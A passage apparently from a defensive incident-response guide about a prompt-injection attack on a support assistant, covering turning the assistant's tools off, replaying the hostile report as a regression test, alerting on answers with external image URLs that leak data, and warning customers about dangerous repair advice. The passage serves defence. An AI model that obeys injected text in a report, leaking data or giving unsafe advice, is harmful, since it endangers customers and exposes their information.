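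6. Add the incident as a test. The team replaces the attacker's address with that of its own test server and runs the hostile report before turning the tools back on. The report then joins the tests for every later release.

If the attack involved dangerous repair advice, the company should warn customers immediately, without waiting for staff to finish collecting evidence, because a customer could have the machine open at that moment.

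The team can rehearse the sequence in the test copy and time how long it takes to turn the tools off after the first canary leaks. Microsoft's measures of success include finding misuse mainly through logging instead of users' reports. In this example the customer noticed first, so the team also needs an alert for answers that contain external image URLs, and a test that triggers it.
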